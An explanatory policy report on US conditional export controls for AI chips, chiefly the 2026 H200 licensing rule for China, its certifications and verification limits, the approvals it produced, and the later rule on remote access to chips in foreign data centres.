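# Conditional Controls on AI Chips, Computing Power and Model Access, and How Their Conditions Are Verified

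## What a conditional control is

A conditional control is a restriction that a government lifts, eases or keeps in force depending on whether someone meets stated conditions that another party can check. Governments can attach such conditions to the chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, to the computing power that customers rent from the chips' owners, and to access to the finished models. For chips, the most important U.S. agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.

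The US rule on exporting the H200, a data-centre chip designed by Nvidia, to China is a current example. Exporters need a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) previously reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that it refused them unless the applicant showed strong reason otherwise. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review from 15 January 2026, provided that the exporter attaches a list of certifications or commits to supplying them before the chips leave. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the chips are not for a military user, that an independent laboratory will test every shipment, and that it has obtained an account of how the buyer screens its own customers. Applications that do not meet this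 condition still face the presumption of denial.

The dates matter because the law has changed often. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first general rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022 and revised it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China (JD Supra, 2026), and the rule on licences came five weeks later. BIS filed a further rule, on remote use of chips, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

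### The four parts

The H200 arrangement, like any other conditional control, has four parts. The restricted items are chips below set limits of processing speed and memory bandwidth that are exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. The condition is a claim that may be true or false, for instance that the buyer will not rent the chips to a company on the US trade blacklist. The evidence is whatever lets an outsider judge that claim, and the consequence is what the government does based on that judgment.

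A control can go wrong at any of these points, including the wording of its condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can compare a chip's speed with a number, but it is much harder to judge whether a buyer's screening of customers is "rigorous", as BIS expects it to be. The exporter has to submit a description of the buyer's procedures, which can be good even if the screening is poor.

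The evidence is also uneven. It is strongest for the chips' speed, which hardly changes after they leave the factory. A laboratory with no stake in the sale measures the speed in the United States before export. It may choose a sample from a batch instead of testing every chip, but its measurements should settle how fast the chips are. The evidence is weakest for conduct in a Chinese data centre months or years after delivery. For this, BIS starts from papers that the exporter collects from the buyer, although it reserves the right to confirm them by any method it thinks fit.

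An exporter that meets the conditions gets a review but no promise of a licence. If the conditions are breached after delivery, revoking the licence does not bring the chips back. BIS can instead fine the people responsible, refer them to prosecutors, or refuse the next application.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) defines verification as obtaining information that determines, with high confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. This report defines it slightly more broadly, to cover conditional controls in general, as obtaining evidence that shows, with stated confidence, whether a condition is being met. The party that must show compliance is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. With the H200, the prover's role is somewhat complicated because the exporter signs certifications about the conduct of the buyer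 and the buyer's customers, and much of what it knows about them comes from the buyer.

### Between a ban and free sale

A conditional control is harder to verify than a ban or free sale because lawful and unlawful chips can sit side by side. The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia at one point pushed for permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China, but the Trump administration never agreed. A Blackwell chip in a Chinese data centre is therefore strong evidence of a breach. Under free sale, nobody needs to check. An H200 in the same building is little evidence either way until someone finds out which licence it came under and who is using it.

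In practice, the case-by-case policy has fallen between the two. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter, according to congressional figures in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). It is unclear how many of the approved chips reached China.

The usual argument for conditions is that they allow trade to continue. In a Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) statement, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that continued sales would keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology. Critics in Congress answer that the chips can speed up Chinese work on weapons and intelligence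 analysis.

A separate argument concerns incentives, and it holds even for someone who does not care about Nvidia's revenue. A buyer under a ban has no lawful supply to lose, while a buyer under conditions does. Suppose that breaking a condition is worth G to the buyer, that detection would cost it L (mostly in chips it could no longer buy), and that the chance of detection is p. The buyer then does better by complying when

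p × L > G.

If the breach is worth $10 million and the lost supply $100 million, the checks have to catch more than one breach in ten. This crude model assumes that the government does cut off a buyer it has caught, but it shows why checks that are far from perfect can be worth having. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that a method that a determined cheat can evade still has value if it makes evasion more expensive.

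The argument against conditions follows from the same inequality. Without checks, p is zero, so the left side is zero however severe the licence's penalties are, and the condition works as a permission. L can also fall. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia told analysts that it was no longer shipping licensed data-centre chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in its third quarter. A buyer that expects no more deliveries has less to lose by misusing the chips it already owns, although other penalties remain.

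Nobody outside the government and the companies seems to know how large p is for the H200. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, told the New York Times that she doubted whether either the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing the diligence needed to make sure that buyers follow the licence terms, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Chinese university with military ties buys Nvidia chips despite trade ban*. Her remark is an informed suspicion, not a measurement. In the official reply, reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), a Commerce spokesperson defended "a lengthy and robust set of licence conditions". That describes the conditions but doesn't quite address Tobin's doubt about how compliance is checked.

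The Khaleej Times article also raises the worry that the buyers influenced the terms. According to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance proposed edits to the conditions while the Commerce Department was still drafting them. The department replies that it has long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants. That explains its discussions with Nvidia, but Alibaba and ByteDance were the prospective customers. It is not clear whether any of their edits were adopted.

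### Chips, computing power and models

How hard a condition is to check depends largely on what it governs. Conditions on chips are the easiest to check because chips are physical objects that have serial numbers and cross borders with paperwork. Chips can still be diverted, which means moved to a place, user or use that the government did not authorise. Some buyers get them from Nvidia, some from server makers, and some from distributors, who typically work through a wide network of small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald point out that Nvidia is not liable for what happens after such a resale unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

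Computing power, or compute, is harder to track. The word covers both the processing capacity of chips and the amount of calculation done with them, and a customer can use it without ever touching a chip. Using chips in someone else's data centre over a network is called remote access, and for a long time the controls largely did not cover it. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company supplying computing capacity was not shipping any goods, software or technology to the user. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could therefore apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries, a trade that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. BIS aimed its rule of November 2026 at this practice. Renting is hard to verify because no chips move when one tenant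 replaces another. An inspector who counts the chips before and after gets the same number, and has to check the data centre's customer records or the machines themselves to detect the change.

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the copying. BIS treated weights as a separate controlled item in the AI Diffusion Rule. The January 2026 rule also bars a buyer that rents out its H200s from transferring weights trained on those chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. Neither testing the chips in the United States nor counting them in China can show whether the buyer has complied. A developer has more control if it keeps the weights to itself and lets customers send requests over a network, because it can inspect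 the requests and cut a customer off.

### Measuring compute: FLOP and TPP

Conditions on chips and compute need units. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as a multiplication. Developers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. Chip makers advertise speed in TFLOPS, which is easy to confuse with that total but is a rate, trillions of these operations per second.

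US export controls measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP): operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. For the H200, Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 1,979 on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia (2023) adds in a footnote that these are speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips part of the arithmetic where the data contain enough zeros. The older H100 has the same listed 8-bit speed, and its datasheet, which survives in a copy as Manuals.plus' *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, puts the speeds without sparsity at half the listed ones. Halving the H200's figures gives

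8-bit numbers: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

16-bit numbers: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The two results agree because the chip runs half as fast when the numbers are twice as long. The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, and the H200 is well below that. The advertised speed would have given 31,664, well over the limit. Since BIS names the H200 as a chip that qualifies, TPP must be calculated from the speed without sparsity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) supports this with an independent estimate from the news site TechCrunch that 12 million TPP corresponds to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 each.

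TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, which limits the chip's performance in some AI work. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, but the H200's memory bandwidth is 4.8 terabytes per second, over 40 per cent more than the 3.35 of the faster version of the H100. The January rule therefore also sets a limit on memory bandwidth, of 6.5 terabytes per second.

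TPP also does not measure how much calculation has taken place. At 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, one H200 could perform at most about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. A thousand H200s could reach 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days, and a hundred could in principle reach the same total in a thousand days, though real runs fall short of these peaks. An inspector who has counted the chips knows how fast the owner can compute, but needs further evidence to learn how long the chips ran and what they computed.

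### Where, who and what for

A check on chips can establish where they are, who uses them, or what they are used for. Avellar and Grunewald sort verification methods into these three kinds. Much confusion about export controls comes from treating an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Checks on location, use and user can give very different answers about the same sale. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000), according to procurement records reported in The Straits Times' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The university has deep ties to the Chinese military and has been on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, since 2001. A check on location would have found the chips in China, where BIS allows some H200s. A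 check on use might also have found nothing alarming, because the university bought them for its management school. The problem with the sale was the user. The university also signed five contracts during the year to rent computing capacity that included H200s, and renting did not require the chips to change owner.

Suppliers usually establish who is buying through a know-your-customer check, in which they find out who the customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Under BIS guidance, exporters should look out for red flags, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs, and must inquire further when they find one. An exporter may not protect itself by staying ignorant, for example by telling its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use. Avellar and Grunewald consider these checks good for screening buyers before export but useless for monitoring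 them afterwards, when an approved buyer may resell its chips or take on new tenants.

How the chips are used is the hardest of the three to establish. An approved company with its chips in the approved building can still run a forbidden workload (the calculation that a group of chips performs). Avellar and Grunewald rated the effectiveness of ten methods and gave "high" to only three, all of them checks on location. They rated know-your-customer checks "medium". Of the two checks on use, they rated one "medium" and the other, which compares the customer's declared purpose with its known line of business, "low". These are two analysts' judgements about methods that could be in place within about a year, and several of the ten are still untried in export control. Even so, the ratings point to a problem for rules like the one of January 2026, in which many of the conditions concern users and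 uses.

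## Conditions on chips licensed for China

The BIS rule of 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) consists of a preamble, which explains the policy, and the regulation itself. The two differ in places, and only the regulation is binding on exporters.

To avoid the presumption of denial, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, and BIS names AMD's MI325X as another chip that qualifies. The bandwidth limit covers all the memory the chip uses, whether or not it is in the same package. Memory that the chip reaches over a link to other hardware may count towards interconnect bandwidth instead, but it must count towards at least one of the two figures.

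The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips from third countries, for transfers between companies within China, and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. A Chinese buyer would therefore need a further licence to transfer its H200s to another company in China, and BIS would probably refuse it.

Nvidia has its H200s assembled in Taiwan, but those bound for China must first pass through the United States. This lets the US government collect a 25 per cent tariff on them, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The regulation itself does not require this payment, although Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* lists it among the rule's conditions. The detour also brings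 the chips to the American laboratory that must test them.

### The nine certifications

The exporter must provide nine certifications, and the evidence for most of them comes from the exporter itself or from what the buyer has told it.

| Certification | Who supplies the evidence | Who could check it | Before or after export |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) US shipments and chip specifications | Exporter | BIS, from sales records; the laboratory, for most specifications | Before |
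| (ii) No harm to US supply | Exporter | BIS, from order books and manufacturing contracts | Partly before; actual delays only after |
| (iii) Exports within 50 per cent of US shipments | Exporter | BIS, from sales and export records | Before |
| (iv) No military or blacklisted users, no weapons use | Exporter, relying on the buyer | BIS and other agencies, from ownership records and intelligence | Identity before; use after |
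| (v) Buyer's customer screening | Buyer, through the exporter | BIS, from the description and later from customer files | Description before; practice after |
| (vi) List of remote users | Buyer, through the exporter | BIS, from blacklists and later from data-centre records | Names before; omissions mostly after |
| (vii) Limits on passing on weights and models | Buyer, through the exporter | Someone with access to the buyer's systems | After |
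| (viii) Physical security of the site | Exporter, describing the buyer's site | A visitor to the site | Either |
| (ix) Laboratory test | Laboratory | BIS, from the results or a second test | Before |

BIS commits in the regulation to "routinely confirm" the "relevant elements" of these certifications, but doesn't specify which elements or how often it will check them. It doesn't seem to have expected much extra paperwork. It forecast 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work for applicants, or about 17 minutes per application. That is a short time to describe a company's supply chain, its buyer and the buyer's customers, but agencies tend to produce such estimates by formula, so the figure is weak evidence of how much detail BIS wants.

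### Protecting supply in the United States

The exporter first reports how many of the chips it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. It also reports the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, and explains any change in these since launch. BIS can check most of this against sales records and the laboratory's results before any chips are exported.

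The exporter also certifies that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips or use capacity at foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) that would otherwise serve American users. These claims are harder to check because doing so requires knowing what would have happened without the sale, and an order book shows that an order was delayed but not why.

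The House Select Committee on China (2026) raised another difficulty in a letter to the Commerce Department the day before the rule took effect. The H200 uses the same type of high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and this memory was in short supply. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s. The regulation mentions foundry capacity but not memory. If a memory shortage held up Blackwell orders, that would still breach the promise about delays, but BIS might not learn of it until American customers were already waiting.

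The 50 per cent cap is easier to judge because it is arithmetic. Suppose that an exporter has shipped 600,000 units of a chip with a TPP of 15,000 to American customers since launch. In the preamble, BIS states the cap as half of the product shipped:

600,000 × 0.5 = 300,000 chips

In the regulation, BIS uses aggregate TPP instead:

600,000 × 15,000 × 0.5 = 4.5 billion TPP

4.5 billion ÷ 15,000 = 300,000 chips

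If the exporter has already sent 200,000 of these chips to China, it may send 100,000 more under either wording. The two wordings give different limits only if the chips for the two countries run at different speeds. If the Chinese version has a TPP of 10,000, a cap counted in units still allows 300,000 chips in total, while a cap of 4.5 billion TPP allows 450,000. The regulation seems to rule this out, because it compares exports with US shipments of "the same" chip, identified by its speed, memory and power consumption. A version made only for China would have no US shipments, so its cap would be zero.

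The count runs from the chip's first US shipment to the date of the application. An older chip with years of US sales therefore has a large allowance, even if few Americans still order it. The wording is also somewhat unclear about whose shipments count. If a chip maker and a server maker both relied on the same 600,000 US sales, each might claim 300,000 exports, and only BIS, which sees both applications, could notice the double counting.

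### Users, tenants and trained models

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users or uses, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the transaction may be on the Entity List, and no listed or military party may get remote access to the chips. BIS can look up the parties' names before export, but it can't observe how the chips are used until they are running.

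The certification uses BIS's own definition of "military". It does not refer to the 1260H list, the Pentagon's separate list of companies that it links to the Chinese military. A company on that list can therefore still qualify.

The exporter must give BIS the buyer's description of how it screens customers and a list of the remote users the buyer intends to serve. The list covers users in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and users elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in one of those places. BIS can check each name, but the list does little to reveal users who have been left out. Even an honest buyer may not realise that a customer is Chinese if it rents through a Singapore company with a concealed owner. The list is also compiled for the application, and the regulation does not explicitly require updates when users change, although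 BIS could add that requirement to an individual licence.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify two promises about trained models. The first is that neither the buyer nor its tenants will pass model weights to undisclosed users. The second is that neither will give a barred party remote access to "any algorithm" trained on the chips, by which BIS presumably means a model. Read literally, the first promise would stop a tenant from publishing weights online, as many Chinese developers do, because anyone could then download them.

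These promises apply only when the chips are rented out, so a company that trains models on its own H200s and has no tenants promises nothing under this certification about where the weights go. They also concern future conduct, so nobody can check them before export. A verifier would have to find out later which models were trained on which chips.

The regulation's requirement for physical security at the site is much weaker than BIS's account of it. BIS says in the summary at the head of the rule that the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures". The regulation only requires the exporter to describe the physical security, and sets no minimum. An inspector could compare the description with the building before the chips arrive, but the exporter does not have to arrange a visit.

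### The laboratory test

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and must not be controlled from China or any other country under a US arms embargo. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export beyond its fee. But the exporter chooses the laboratory and presumably pays it, which gives the laboratory some reason to keep the exporter happy. As a strong check on this, BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the laboratory's clients then lose case-by-case review until they name another.

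Every shipment must be tested, but the laboratory tests only a representative sample of chips from a batch. It measures each sampled chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, and certifies that the results are at or below the figures in the licence application. If the whole batch was made to one design on one production line, a few chips should be a large enough sample.

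A sample is less good at finding a few faster chips among many ordinary ones. If a share f of a large batch is wrong and the laboratory tests n chips at random, the chance that it finds at least one wrong chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If one chip in a hundred is wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one wrong chip, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. If only one in a thousand is wrong, the chance with a sample of 300 falls to 26 per cent. BIS did not fix a sample size, but that may not matter much, because an exporter would gain little by hiding a few fast chips in a shipment of thousands.

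The laboratory test provides no evidence of how a chip is later used, because it measures only properties of the hardware and takes place before the buyer receives the chip. An H200 would give the same readings in an online retailer's data centre as in a missile laboratory. The regulation also does not require the laboratory to record serial numbers, so its certificate may not help an inspector recognise the same chips in China.

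### What BIS approved

Export licence records are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of them, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated report on the documents, puts total approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 at 879,868 chips in 21 applications, citing a BIS summary dated 11 May.

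BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) adds about 150,000 for ByteDance and its subsidiary, half from Nvidia and half from AMD, and nearly 100,000 for the ride-hailing company DiDi. That leaves roughly 360,000 for other buyers. If exporters shipped all the approved chips, the 50 per cent cap would require American customers to have received at least 1.76 million of the two models.

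BIS refused or reduced some requests. Business Today reports that Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. The claim about Tencent is hard to reconcile with an application described by J News Network, in which Nvidia asked to send Tencent 445,000 H200s. Nvidia may have later reduced the request.

Nvidia filed that application on 19 December 2025, almost four weeks before the rule. Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025) described reviews as under way on 22 December, so some applications preceded the rule. It is less clear whether any approvals did, because the published accounts start the period in December but do not date the individual licences. An application still pending on 15 January needed the nine certifications to get case-by-case review, since the regulation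 makes no exception for earlier applications. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* quotes a Commerce Department statement that bases the department's H200 licensing on the January rule.

The committee stressed that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which together account for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total, are all on the Pentagon's list. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, called this share "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The timing of the listings somewhat weakens his point. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* found that only Tencent, which accounts for 17 per cent of the total, had been on the list since January 2025. The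 Pentagon briefly added the other three in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, and named them again in June, after BIS had approved the licences. McGuire's doubt still holds, because BIS reviews applications case by case and can refuse a company that meets every certification.

Far fewer chips reached China than BIS approved. The records list the approved licences as not shipped. Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had clearance but none had received any chips, according to Outlook India. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had gone to mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

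The Chinese government was also holding up deliveries. In August it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, under its own case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company reportedly had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. If the chips have to be in another country, the two governments' conditions conflict, because BIS keeps its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

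The number of chips shipped can be roughly estimated from Nvidia's sales to China, which were $2.4 billion in the three months to October. Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about $61,500 per H200 in October, and at that price the sales correspond to 39,000 chips. Nvidia's own price is presumably lower and the number of chips higher, but even half that price would imply only 78,000 chips, less than a tenth of what BIS approved.

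### Approved companies with empty offices

The New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Business Times, checked whether the companies on the applications were where they claimed to be, which BIS could have done before approving any of them. BIS had approved a firm called New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers. Reporters found its listed address in a Beijing industrial park empty, and the property managers had no record of the company. When BIS approved the firm, its address was a compound where thousands of other firms were registered on paper.

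Maginfra, another recently created firm with approval to assemble servers, had a small locked room with a few desks. Analysts told the Times they believed it was an offshoot of Inspur, which is on the Entity List for working with the Chinese military. The two companies share personnel and patents. New Matrix's owners have ties to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the US government added to the Entity List in 2024. Two more companies with approval to buy H200s, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, have corporate ties to military suppliers.

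The findings point to a gap in the certifications. The exporter describes customer screening and physical security for the "ultimate consignee", the company that finally receives the chips. New Matrix and Maginfra were to handle the chips on the way there. The military bar covers them as parties to the transaction, but the exporter does not have to describe the premises where they would unpack and install thousands of H200s. An empty office does not prove that anyone diverted a chip, since a server assembler may work somewhere other than its registered address. Having ties to a blacklisted firm is also not the same as being blacklisted.

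These companies had more than a marginal role in the trade. According to J News Network, both appeared on several Nvidia applications, as did a third firm, Aivres Systems, which raised similar concerns for the committee. The committee called the firms possible smuggling fronts, which goes further than the evidence in the Times investigation. Searching Chinese corporate records and visiting the address would at least have given BIS reason to ask who was behind them.

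### The dispute over the sales

President Trump argued that H200 sales would keep American firms ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters. In December 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued to Republican senators that export restrictions had not slowed Chinese progress and that Chinese customers would refuse degraded chips, as the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reports. The administration can also point to the cap because, with Blackwell chips still barred, Chinese buyers can get at most half as much computing power from H200s as American customers have.

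The House Select Committee on China (2025) replied that progress in AI depends on total computing power, however efficient each chip is, and cited a report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was relying on smuggled Nvidia chips. Lawmakers and expert witnesses at a January hearing also warned of the military risk, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

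Trump's argument has some force if each H200 sold in China takes a sale from a Chinese manufacturer, but if those manufacturers can sell everything they produce anyway, each import adds to China's total supply of AI chips. The Chinese government has been slow to approve purchases, partly to promote domestic chips, which suggests that it too expects imports to take business from its own manufacturers. That supports Trump's reasoning, but Beijing's limits also keep the benefit small. None of the nine certifications produces evidence on whether H200s replace Chinese chips or add to them.

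Mast wants Congress to have a say as well. He compared chips with fighter jets and missiles in the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which already reviews sales of those weapons abroad. The committee advanced his chip export bill in January, according to Roll Call (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that lawmakers were trying again to pass restrictions that had failed the year before. She also accused Nvidia of having "sold nearly a million advanced chips to China" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If her figure came from the licensing records, it covers export approvals for Nvidia and AMD together, and most of those chips seem never to have been shipped.

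Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated after he resigned in November, told the senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that the company had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia has created a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, and that its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls.

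These changes matter for the January rule because BIS relies on the exporter for much of its evidence. After Nvidia's general counsel testified in private on 2 December, Mast said that the company probably had controls "like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). That is one hostile lawmaker's account of a closed session, and Nvidia's new staff may do better. Only BIS can tell Congress how often it has independently confirmed a certification. Mast's committee asked Kessler to testify in early December, but he had not publicly agreed by the time Eastland and Ford reported on the licensing records.

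## Conditions on data centres outside the United States

BIS's conditions on H200 sales cover only chips that go to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company can also rent American chips in a data centre in another country, and someone can smuggle chips from there into China. From 2024, BIS tried to limit both risks by vetting some foreign buyers before they received chips. Since November 2026 it has relied mainly on a rule about whom a foreign data centre may serve.

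### Approving buyers in advance

The validated end-user programme lets companies that BIS has vetted receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres from 2 October 2024 and promised to judge applicants by "detailed and verifiable criteria". Applicants had to identify their owners and customers and explain how they protected their sites and networks. They also had to accept visits from US officials and report regularly to BIS. A visit is better evidence than an exporter's description of the building, but it cannot show which tenants the data centre takes on later.

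BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have extended licensing worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier. Most countries in the middle tier had a cap of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, until the end of 2027, and buyers needed validated status to get chips beyond it. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year needed no licence.

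A company from a top-tier country could apply for "universal" status, which let it build data centres in much of the world under one approval. BIS's regulations required such a company to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. The company could also place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the top tier, counting the chips of its parents and subsidiaries. A company with 400 million TPP could have placed 100 million TPP, or about 6,300 H100s, outside the top tier. To check this limit, BIS would have needed a count of the company's chips everywhere, because a count at one foreign site would cover only part of the total.

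The Diffusion Rule also covered renting out chips. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, some buyers had to certify that they would not transfer chips outside the top tier, and giving customers elsewhere access over a network counted as a transfer. For orders above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment.

None of this was put into practice. BIS gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule, but announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how well it could have policed the caps.

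Two large buyers in the Gulf, G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Humain in Saudi Arabia, received individual approvals instead. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. If each chip counts as one B300 processor, which has about 54,000 TPP according to The National Law Review, each company could buy about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most middle-tier countries. The department announced the requirements only in general terms, so outsiders cannot easily tell what evidence the two companies must supply, or whether the terms restrict who may own or rent from their data centres.

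### What survived the rescission

BIS formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 but kept some of the surrounding controls. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and a second article in the National Law Review (2026) set out most of the changes.

| Measure | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Country tiers and caps | Removed |
| Exception for orders of up to 26.9 million TPP | Removed |
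| Validated status for data centres | Removed |
| General validated end-user programme | Kept |
| Exception for chips sent abroad during manufacturing | Kept |
| US jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips | Kept |
| Licences for the UAE | Required, unless only preapproved entities take part; presumption of approval |
| Licences for certain other countries, including Saudi Arabia | Required; presumption of approval |

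The rescission of the Diffusion Rule also removed the control on model weights. The UAE's special treatment comes from a separate July 2026 rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes that rule's exception for preapproved entities. The rescission probably does not cancel existing licences such as those for G42 and Humain, because they never depended on the Diffusion Rule's tiers.

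When BIS removed validated status for data centres, it ended a programme that gave it direct contact with their operators. It now gets much of its evidence from chip sellers, as it does for the H200.

### The rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning that BIS put it into force before taking public comments. It concerns companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or any of about 20 other countries under a US arms embargo ("restricted companies"). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the chips' combined TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case.

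The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country, including close allies, but not to those in the United States, as The National Law Review points out, because the chips in them haven't been exported. A Chinese company could rent a thousand H100s in Virginia without triggering this control, though US investigators would get records more easily from an operator there than from one in Malaysia.

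An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between connected sites. For example, it might rent a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Indonesia. Each group has 6.3 million TPP, and together they have 12.7 million. If the sites share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, they are "linked data centres" and BIS adds the two figures, even if the link between them is only digital.

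The ultimate-parent test covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS also expects data centres to find out whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer, so that companies can't avoid the test through a spin-off or a reorganisation. Holland & Knight thinks this may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" from ownership to control. A Singapore company with a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder may have no Chinese parent, but the data centre still has to find out who controls it.

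The rule also covers indirect access, where a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. Read broadly, this could include a European start-up that trains a model on rented chips and then sells it to a firm in Shanghai. The data centre would have to know about its customer's customers, even though the customer may not have any yet when it signs the contract.

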